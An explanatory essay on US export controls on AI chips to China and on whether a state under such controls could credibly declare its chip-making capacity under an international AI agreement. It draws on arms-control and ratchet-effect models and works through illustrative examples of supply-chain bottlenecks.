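# Export controls and the mutual disclosure of chip-making capacity

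## Chip export controls and proposals to declare chip production

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and allies such as the Netherlands and Japan restrict some of the same equipment. The US government's stated reason is that Chinese military and intelligence services could use the computing power. Over roughly the same years, researchers who fear that people could lose control of advanced AI have drafted international agreements under which the United States and China would jointly limit AI development and check each other's compliance. Such an agreement needs a count of chips that starts at the factories, because a limit on computing would achieve little if either side could secretly build more processors.

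Export controls are meant to shrink China's chip output, while the declaration proposals would have China, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and other chipmaking countries state their output. A capacity declaration is a state's formal account of what its chip plants can make and do make, in stated units and for a stated period. A government might declare that its plants can finish 60,000 AI chips a month and that they finished 45,000 in March. No state has to make such a declaration today. Whether China could sensibly make one to a country trying to hold back China's chip industry depends a good deal on how chips are made and how the controls work.

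### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia, a California company, designs the vast majority of AI chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. The processor design goes to a foundry, a plant that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry's machines build the circuits on a silicon wafer about 30 centimetres across, over hundreds of steps. They coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light (lithography), etch material away and add new layers. A finished wafer holds a few dozen large processors, called dies at this stage, and some of them do not work. The share that work, called the yield, can determine whether the plant is profitable.

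Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. In 2025, most AI chips were made using versions of TSMC's "five-nanometre" process (the name refers to a generation of technology, not an actual measurement), and probably only two or three plants could run that process.

A processor on its own is of little use for AI, because a large model needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies and placing them right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM business. Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and the memory stacks into one unit. TSMC does much of this work itself, and specialist assembly companies such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States do some of the rest. Testing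 and assembly into servers follow.

The stage of production that can support the fewest finished chips, called the binding stage, limits how many a country can make. Suppose that each month a country's foundries produce 100,000 working processor dies and its memory makers supply 300,000 HBM stacks, and that each finished chip needs one die and six stacks. Memory is then the binding stage, and the country can finish only 50,000 chips a month. Doubling foundry output would not increase that total, but 10% more memory would add 5,000 chips.

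A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that a refusal to sell would cut a buyer's output. The best known is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes it. Other chokepoints include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the etching and deposition tools of a handful of American and Japanese firms, and chip-design software. China's leading foundry, SMIC, has no access to EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns in repeated passes on older equipment, which takes longer and spoils more dies.

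Because the supply chain is so narrow, officials who want to stop a country from making AI chips have only a few suppliers to persuade, and those who want to count the world's AI chips have only a few plants to watch. AI chips are also easy to recognise when they leave the plant. Phone processors may come from the same foundry, but they lack an AI chip's large HBM capacity and dense blocks of circuitry for multiplying matrices.

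### Denial and verification

A denial regime is a set of export controls and sanctions meant to keep a state from acquiring or making a technology. A verification regime is a set of declarations, inspections and other monitoring that the parties to an agreement use to check each other's compliance.

Under export controls, the state imposing them gathers information about its target from intelligence, licence applications, company reports and customs records. It keeps most of what it learns to itself, and the target has strong reasons to hide what it can. Under verification, the state that owns the chip plants declares the information, the other parties check it, and all of them end up with roughly the same figures.

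The two regimes also have different criteria for success. A denial regime succeeds if the target makes fewer chips, and a verification regime succeeds if each side knows how many the other makes. If China's output of AI chips fell from 800,000 one year to 500,000 the next because a supplier of a critical part had stopped delivering, a denial regime would have succeeded, even if nobody in Washington knew either number to within 100,000. If output rose to 1.2 million and inspectors confirmed the figure, a verification regime would have succeeded, though whether 1.2 million chips was too many would depend on the limits the parties had agreed.

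Export controls and proposals to declare chip production can be compatible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that export controls can make monitoring easier because they concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so a verification regime needs the cooperation of fewer governments. This benefit comes from keeping chips out of third countries. It does not help in the harder case, where the state under export controls is also the one whose declaration other states want.

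### The legal tools of control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American controls. It has four main instruments.

The simplest control is the item list. BIS classifies each sensitive product, and the classification determines which destinations require a licence. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China once its TPP reaches 4,800. HBM has its own entry in the same part of the list.

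An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item. An etching machine sold to a plant that makes simple chips for cars may need no licence, but the same machine needs one if the seller knows that the plant makes advanced processors. In the American regulations, "knows" covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, so sellers have to ask questions about their customers.

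BIS's Entity List names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, and BIS usually refuses these licences. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has been on the list since 2019, and SMIC since 2020.

None of these would reach very far if American law covered only goods shipped from the United States, since most of the chip industry is elsewhere. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export law to certain goods made abroad if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. For example, if a company in Shenzhen designs a processor and a foundry in Taiwan makes it with American tools, the foundry may need permission from BIS to deliver it, even if the processor never enters the United States. BIS widened the rule in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule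 binds foreign companies in practice because those that ignore it risk losing the American supplies they depend on.

### The controls in December 2026

China can legally buy some AI chips. In January 2026 BIS changed how it judges licence applications, through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The seller must also show that the Chinese orders will not take foundry capacity away from American customers, and the buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users.

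Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy on these terms, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described "a paucity of orders" from China, which is trying to build its own supply of chips, and judged that effort to be "probably many years behind". Bessent has a policy to defend, so his judgement of China's progress deserves some caution. A verified declaration of chip production would settle questions of this kind.

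The newest control concerns remote access to chips outside China. A Chinese company that could not import the best processors could still rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. BIS addressed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026. BIS explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. The announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation.

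The rule's central provision is an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP, as the law firm Morrison Foerster sets out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, at 15,800 units each. An operator cannot get under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share their resources over a network.

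A data centre that buys chips for a permitted purpose also needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese customer above the threshold. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

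The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, five countries where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files certain reports. The rule narrows the ways foundries can show that a customer's chip falls outside the controls, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

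Some of this may change, as BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be key issues for industry. The firm also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of Chinese companies' earlier rentals of chips abroad "contestable".

The rule is relevant to declarations because of how it gathers information. Data centres, foundries and exporters must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and part of what they find reaches BIS through licence applications and reports. The United States will probably learn a fair amount this way about China's use of foreign computing power, but it will learn much less about what Chinese plants produce at home, where BIS cannot count on a cooperative seller to ask the questions.

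China objected the day after the announcement. A spokesperson for its commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry asked for consultation and threatened unspecified countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way".

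### What verification proposals ask of chip plants

The most detailed proposals for monitoring chip production come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. At the institute, Scher and Thiergart surveyed the available methods without committing to one treaty. One question they ask is how a country could know where another country's AI chips are. They answer that the parties would first establish where the chips are at a starting date, either from each side's own report backed by physical inspection or by monitoring the fabrication plants, and would then keep the chips under watch.

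Monitoring could be low-tech, with inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Governments could start immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Alternatively, each chip could report its own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, which would time its replies. This would avoid most of the visits and might reveal only the chip's general area, but it requires a secret key inside the chip that a determined government cannot extract. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

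Both methods depend on what happens at the factory. Inspectors who count chips in data centres will miss any smuggled out of the plant, and a location-reporting chip works only if the plant built the mechanism in properly. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres. Another is that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a violator might not need a large, conspicuous building. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections could help check a government's claims about its chip production. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the technical methods they describe need years of research, and they list tracking the chip supply chain among the work that should start early.

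The institute later drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

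A limit that low makes accurate production figures very important. If the imaginary country above, which makes 50,000 chips a month, hid one month's output, it would have enough for more than 3,000 clusters of 16 chips, each at the treaty's limit for clusters outside monitored facilities, or for one very large secret data centre.

Under Article VI of the draft treaty, monitoring would cover HBM production, processor die fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as key inputs such as EUV machines. This would bring new chips under monitoring before anyone could divert them. The article also gives treaty members better trade terms than non-members. If monitoring proved impossible, the fallback would be a ban on making new AI chips. Inspectors would still need access to the plants under a ban, to confirm that foundries were making only other kinds of chip.

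This kind of tracking counts the chips that plants make. A capacity declaration would add how many they could make, which monitors could use to question the reported output. If a country says its plants can finish 60,000 chips a month but reports making 20,000, the other parties will want to see that the remaining machines are idle. The drawback is that a government has to disclose its industry's limits as well as its output.

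Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and that verification could leak sensitive information. They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The diplomatic record supports this, since no agreement in force obliges the United States, China or any other country to declare how many AI chips it makes or could make.

### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

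China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The setting is a little awkward because trade negotiators also argue about tariffs and chip sales.

Later that month President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington. The two sides agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", or SI, the term President Donald Trump prefers, where the Chinese one uses AI. The dialogue's stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and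 benefits", which does not commit either government to disclose anything.

Treasury Secretary Bessent raised expectations a little for the next summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. Six days later, the Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule.

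After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent reported a firmer agreement that humans must be involved in any major military action in which AI plays a part. The Chinese readout, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer and does not mention a military agreement. In it, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how a military agreement would work.

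It is unclear whether the dialogue round planned for November took place. Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's remarks after the summit, as reported by AsiaOne, mention a separate session, an exchange of testing methods, or declarations of chip production. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.

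## The argument that disclosure and denial cannot coexist

A government might refuse to declare its chip production for ordinary political reasons, and better relations between Washington and Beijing could remove some of those. The export controls create a more stubborn reason. While the United States is trying to hold down China's output of AI chips, an honest account of how China makes them could help it do so, and Chinese officials can see that as well as anyone. The argument has four premises:

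1. A useful capacity declaration contains facts that the sanctioning state lacks.
2. Those facts would make its controls more effective.
3. The sanctioning state cannot credibly promise not to use them.
4. The declaring state foresees this, so it refuses to declare, or it lies.

If all four are true, the United States cannot have both its controls and honest Chinese declarations. Specialists disagree about this. According to the online magazine Domino Theory, some think a US–China dialogue on AI safety requires sustained or tighter chip controls, while others think it requires looser ones.

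### How each premise could fail

The first premise is false if American intelligence already has the figures. Even then, a declaration could be useful because it would commit China to a number that inspectors might later show to be wrong. The premise also fails if China could declare something useful but very general, such as one national total. But a general declaration is hard to check. Scher and Thiergart list several verification methods, including inspection to confirm that plants "have the manufacturing capacity claimed", and inspectors could not do this without knowing which plants and machines make up the total.

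The second premise is false if the new facts do not help officials decide what to restrict. Suppose the United States learns that Chinese plants finished 45,000 AI chips in March. That shows China's progress, but not how to slow it. If the declaration also showed that a memory shortage had limited output, officials would know which suppliers to approach. Some facts might even weaken the case for controls, such as evidence that Chinese plants were managing well without foreign equipment.

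The third premise is false if the United States can bind itself, or if whoever receives the declarations can keep the sensitive parts from the American government. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would pass all declarations, monitoring data and inspection results to both the American and Chinese governments, so that each could check compliance for itself. This is understandable, since neither government is likely to rely on someone else's summary for its security. But it would give the details of Chinese chip plants to the American government, which writes the export controls.

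The fourth premise is false if China expects to gain more from an agreement than it would lose from better-aimed controls, and if inspectors would probably catch a lie. Whether the premise holds therefore depends heavily on what the other side offers.

This is a matter of degree. China might accept a disclosure that made the controls slightly more effective if it got enough in return. To say when the losses would outweigh the gains, one needs some way of comparing them.

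### A model of arms control

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because the inspections that would prove compliance may also reveal things that would help the other side in a conflict. Military spending took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, and two rivals could save money by agreeing on whatever outcome an arms race would produce. Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why rivals seldom do this, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect.

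The model has two states, A and B. B can arm, and A can monitor B and take a costly action against it. In the chip case, A is the United States, B is China, and arming means making AI chips beyond an agreed limit. The costly action could be an invasion, limited strikes, covert support for a coup, an arms build-up, or sanctions to constrain B's military. Coe and Vaynman treat these as equivalent because each is costly for A and preserves A's power relative to B.

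In each period, the two states divide something worth 1. A either takes the costly action, which ends the game, or offers a division. B decides whether to admit monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can then spend resources trying to arm. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out immediately, but B is now stronger and can demand a better division. If it fails, A has some chance of noticing the attempt. Under an arms control deal, A gives B a larger share as long as A sees no cheating.

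Coe and Vaynman first consider a deal in which B admits no monitoring and A relies on its own spies, intercepts and satellites. They call this a closed deal, and they show that it is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ<sub>c</sub>(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> − V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup>)

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |
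| λ | Chance that one attempt at arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ<sub>c</sub> | Chance that A detects a failed attempt when B is closed to monitoring | 0.05 or 0.2 |
| S | Surplus from a deal: the total value available, minus what A and B would get between them if the deal collapsed | 0.5 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt | 0.05 |
| W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> | B's value from conflict once it is newly armed | 1.5 more than V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup> |
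| V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup> | B's value if A catches it cheating and ends the deal | See above |

The left side is what B risks by cheating. S is the largest reward A can offer for good behaviour, and B loses it if A finds out, either because the attempt succeeds (λ) or because it fails and A detects it (τ<sub>c</sub>(1 − λ)). The right side is B's expected gain from arming minus the cost of trying.

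With the values in the table, the temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.085. If A has a 5% chance of detecting a failed attempt, B risks only 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) × 0.5, or about 0.065, so B would cheat. A knows this, so there is no deal. At a 20% chance of detection, B risks 0.126 and the deal holds. The chance of detection must be above about 10% for the deal to hold.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement. It rises if B can arm quickly or if arming would change the balance of power a lot. It is also harder to meet when the weapon looks like something civilian. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. They failed to limit air forces because civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to military production,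 and outsiders had trouble estimating the capacity of a rapidly growing aircraft industry.

Chip plants are large and few, as shipyards were, but a foundry can make phone processors and AI chips in the same building, and nobody can count its working dies from a satellite. American intelligence may therefore not meet the transparency requirement without China's help, which is why people propose declarations.

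### When openness undoes the deal

If B admits monitoring, A's chance of detection rises from τ<sub>c</sub> to a higher value, τ<sub>o</sub>. Coe and Vaynman call this an open deal. It must pass the same test against secret cheating, with τ<sub>o</sub> in place of τ<sub>c</sub> and with the punishment values adjusted, since A might now take its costly action while it can still see inside B. An open deal must also pass a second test:

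1 + δW<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup> − k + δ[λW<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> + (1 − λ)V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup>] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup> is what A would get from the costly action while B is open, and V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup> is what B would get with no deal while it is closed. The 1 at the start is the value of the current period, which the two have already divided. The terms with k and the square brackets give B's prospects if it expels the inspectors and starts arming. The right side is the total value of the game, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The inequality means the total must be large enough to give each state at least what it could get by walking out.

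With the same illustrative numbers, disclosure can break this condition. Without a deal the two states get 9.5 between them, so a deal creates 0.5 to share. B could get about 0.09 more than its no-deal value by shutting out monitors and arming, so the deal has to give B at least that much of the surplus. This leaves at most about 0.41 for A. If A could use what it learns from monitoring to impose sanctions that get it, say, 0.6 more than its no-deal value, no division of the surplus would satisfy both states. A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, and B, knowing this, would not allow monitoring. A higher chance of catching B cheating would not help, because the problem is now A's use of the information.

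Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that A prefers to use the information against B. A deal needs a level of openness that meets both requirements, and such a level may not exist. But the model implies that if openness gave A no advantage in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempted B was to cheat.

Voluntary reports can do damage even without spies among the inspectors, because the other side can infer things that the reports leave out. For chips, this might be fairly simple. A foundry that declares its processor output and its packaging output separately has shown which of the two limits its production.

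Between the wars, Britain's Admiralty similarly opposed arms inspections, partly because they would show how low its stocks of war material had fallen. One minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that if France saw the shortage, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help against a German attack. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off behind Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors in the 1990s and in many Cold War negotiations. The documents they cite are good evidence that governments worried about exposure, but weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome, because a government that opposes an agreement for other reasons can still claim to be worried about spies.

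In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that when there is no deal, B refuses monitoring even though A already knows that it is arming, only to avoid giving A an advantage. A Chinese refusal to declare would therefore be poor evidence that China was hiding chips. The appendix also extends the model to two states that can both arm and monitor each other. A severe trade-off for either state is then enough to prevent a deal, so American reluctance could prevent one just as Chinese reluctance could.

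### When the sanctions have already begun

In the model, A threatens the costly action, and carrying it out ends the game. The chip controls, by contrast, have been in force since 2022, and the United States and China have kept negotiating. Coe and Vaynman do not cover this situation, so what follows extends their reasoning.

The most important difference is when openness harms B. In the model, it harms B only if A breaks the deal. If sanctions are already in place, A can immediately use what it learns to improve them, and this doesn't break the deal unless the deal forbids it. If B lost only 0.05 a period from disclosure, in the units of the example, its total loss over time would be 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, which is the whole surplus from the deal. A might be able to compensate B, since A gains some of what B loses. But in the chip case the obvious compensation would be to license more sales,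 which means relaxing the controls.

The surplus is probably smaller too, because it comes from the costs that the two sides avoid by making a deal, and many of those costs continue if the controls do. American toolmakers still lose sales, and Chinese foundries still have to work around missing machines. If S were 0.2 instead of 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, deterring cheating would require A to have about a 41% chance of detecting a failed attempt, up from 10%. A would probably have to ask for more intrusive monitoring to reach that level, which would reveal more.

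One difference favours a deal: a state that is already imposing sanctions can offer to lift some of them and can credibly threaten to restore them. This could make a declaration worthwhile for China. But such a deal would trade some denial for disclosure, so it does not refute the claim that full denial and honest disclosure exclude each other.

Recent events have not made American promises of restraint easier to believe. China's foreign ministry joined its commerce ministry in complaining that the remote-access rule went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, and the ministry would probably complain about any new control. Still, if China believes the United States has just gone back on an understanding, it will want more than a new one before it opens its chip plants.

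The White House has also openly linked information to restrictions. On 29 November, economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the United States would tighten chip controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Hassett was talking about smuggled or diverted chips, not Chinese production, but a Chinese official deciding what to declare could reasonably expect the United States to respond to production figures in the same way.

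### The ratchet effect

Economists studied a version of this problem much earlier, in Soviet factories. Planners set each factory a target and paid a bonus for meeting it, but the manager knew far better than they did what the factory could produce. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, Weitzman (1976) separates two problems with this system. Managers understated what they could produce, to get an easy target. They also held back output, because the planners used this year's output as the starting point for next year's target. Economists call the second problem the ratchet effect, since the target tends only to rise. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) calls the practice of basing future targets on current performance "an almost universal feature of economic planning".

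A government declaring its chip-making capacity would be tempted to cheat, either by understating what its plants can make or by slowing them down during the months being measured.

In 1971, Soviet planners introduced a clever remedy for understated capacity. Each factory chose its own target, and the bonus was designed so that a factory earned the most by setting the target at what it could really make. Suppose the planners suggest a target of 100 units with a bonus of 1,000 roubles. The factory gains 10 roubles for each unit it adds to the target, earns 7 for each unit it produces beyond the target, and loses 13 for each unit it falls short. A factory that can make 120 units gets 1,200 roubles if it sets a target of 120. If it sets a target of 100 or 140 and makes 120, it gets 1,140.

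The scheme works because the planners reward a factory for admitting to more capacity. Export controls do roughly the reverse, and the US Congress is very unlikely to pay China a bonus for each additional AI chip it could make. Weitzman also notes that the reform did not fully eliminate the ratchet effect, although it helped that the planners intended to keep the terms fixed for five years at a time.

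Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, explain why the ratchet effect is so hard to get rid of. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees the project's cost but does not know whether a low cost came from natural efficiency or hard work. After the first period, it revises the payment scheme using what it has learned. Laffont and Tirole prove that when efficiency can vary continuously, no first-period scheme will make every type of firm reveal its efficiency.

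The reason is that a firm already choosing its best level of effort loses very little by pretending to be slightly less efficient. The loss grows roughly with the square of the pretence, while the benefit, an easier scheme in the second period, grows in proportion to it. If a firm loses 1 now and gains 10 later by pretending to be one unit less efficient, it will pretend. The firm closest to it in efficiency will do the same, and the regulator cannot tell the two apart.

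The problem would disappear if the regulator could bind itself in advance. It would offer the same scheme in both periods, in effect promising not to use what it learned in the first. Laffont and Tirole think regulators often cannot do this, and the first reason they give is that one administration cannot bind the next. That reason applies rather well to American export controls, which BIS can change by issuing a rule.

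The comparison is limited because a Soviet planner wanted more output from the factory, while the United States wants less from China. So it is not obvious which way China would lie. It might understate its capacity, to hide secret production or to look less threatening. It might equally exaggerate, to persuade Washington that the controls had failed and should be lifted. Inspectors could catch an exaggeration by asking to see the machines, but machines in an undeclared building are harder to find.

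The ratchet effect is also less universal than the theory might suggest. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) study a simpler case with two types of firm. They find that a planner who cannot make binding promises can sometimes still get firms to tell the truth by offering them better terms. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987) show that managers understate capacity only under certain conditions.

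More recent evidence from businesses supports this. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, reports that companies raised targets after a good year, but that managers who had performed well found their next targets easier. This pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which the ratchet effect was substantial without competition in the labour market and nearly vanished with it.

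These conditions are mostly absent in the chip case. A worker whose employer punishes high output can look for another employer, but a Chinese foundry that loses an American supplier has few alternatives, and several of those are in countries that restrict the same equipment. Washington and Beijing also lack credible long-term commitments.

### Daley's feedback loop

In the arguments so far, the parties settle the amount of monitoring once. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks demands for monitoring can escalate. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all AI training runs above a certain size. He starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off and adds the effects of better analysis and domestic politics.

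In Daley's account, a state that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves the other side less sure that the state is complying. Better analysis can restore some of that certainty, but it can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless, especially in combination with satellite images, hiring records and power consumption. The disclosing state also has to consider what future AI systems might work out from data it gives away today. Better monitoring technology can therefore make agreement harder, because the disclosing state assumes the worst and becomes more restrictive while the other side asks for more access.

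Domestic opponents make this worse, because they can point to any remaining uncertainty as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. Daley gives the example of the nuclear test ban negotiations in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, not technical calculations. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

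Daley writes about training runs, but the same loop could arise with chip plants. China might declare a single annual total. If American analysts could not reconcile it with their own estimates, Congress might demand monthly figures for each plant. China would refuse because those figures would show where production gets stuck, and senators would ask what it had to hide. If BIS tightened a control in the meantime, China would have another reason to refuse, one that is absent from Daley's example.

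The loop may not have to continue. Coe and Vaynman describe a negotiation that reversed it. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own plants either. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory and devised a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was mostly trying to hide its own incompetence. These changes led to the 1987 INF Treaty. Daley also thinks states can slow the loop, mainly through monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from all other information.

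### Whether China has much left to lose

The main reply to the whole argument is that China is already under such heavy restrictions that declaring its capacity could not make things much worse. Better information helps a sanctioning state only if there is something left to restrict, so the second premise fails for a country that is already denied nearly everything.

For finished AI chips, the reply has some force, because a threat to withhold them is weak if China has already decided to do without them. The January 2026 licensing policy would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s by some researchers' estimates, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that researchers expected Chinese plants to make in the year. But China has shown little interest in buying them.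 An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese regulators no longer consider American chip companies reliable and would not let Chinese AI companies depend on their chips, even if those companies wanted to.

The reply is much weaker for the equipment, parts and services that go into making chips. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China is still the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment, and that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese plants keep restricted tools running. In the committee's view, the United States "has not fully leveraged this dependency". The committee favours a hard line on China and has reason to emphasise what remains to be done, but Washington could still cut the trade it describes. The research firm Rhodium Group sets out a similar option, in which the United States would use its reach over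 foreign companies to cut off outside support for China's chip production.

The volume of the remaining trade is also a poor measure of the harm that losing it would do. A foundry may have replaced nearly all its foreign suppliers but still depend on one imported part for an essential machine. If the part costs a few thousand dollars, it will hardly show up in trade statistics, but the foundry's output could stop when its spares run out. Although a state in this position has less trade to lose, it has more reason not to disclose what is left.

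This is a problem for the reply, because a capacity declaration covers production, where China still has a lot to lose. China's position would improve as it replaced foreign tools with its own, since a declaration would then expose fewer chokepoints. If Bessent's estimate is right, that is probably many years away.

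## What a capacity declaration would show a sanctioning state

Whether a declaration would tell American officials anything new depends on what China would have to disclose, which nobody has settled. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include plant inspections.

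A full declaration might cover finished chips per quarter, wafers started on each process, yield, HBM stacks, packaging throughput, installed tools listed by maker, and stocks of components and spare parts.

### A worked example

Suppose a country makes AI chips that each need two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for China.

| Stage | Monthly output | Needed per chip | Chips this would support |
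|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 20,000 wafers × 60 dies × 40% yield = 480,000 | 2 | 240,000 |
| HBM | 1,000,000 stacks | 8 | 125,000 |
| Packaging | 180,000 packages | 1 | 180,000 |

The country can finish 125,000 chips a month, the smallest figure in the last column. If a foreign government cut its HBM supply by 10%, it would lose 12,500 chips a month. A 10% cut in wafers would not reduce its output, because the remaining dies would still be enough for 216,000 chips. Wafer output would have to fall by about 48% before the country finished fewer chips.

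The table also shows which smuggled parts would raise output. Smuggling in 100,000 HBM stacks would add 12,500 chips a month, but smuggling in 2,000 processor wafers would add none. If the memory shortage ended, output would rise only to 180,000 chips a month, because packaging would then be the limit. Officials who knew this could prepare the next restriction in advance.

### How stocks change the answer

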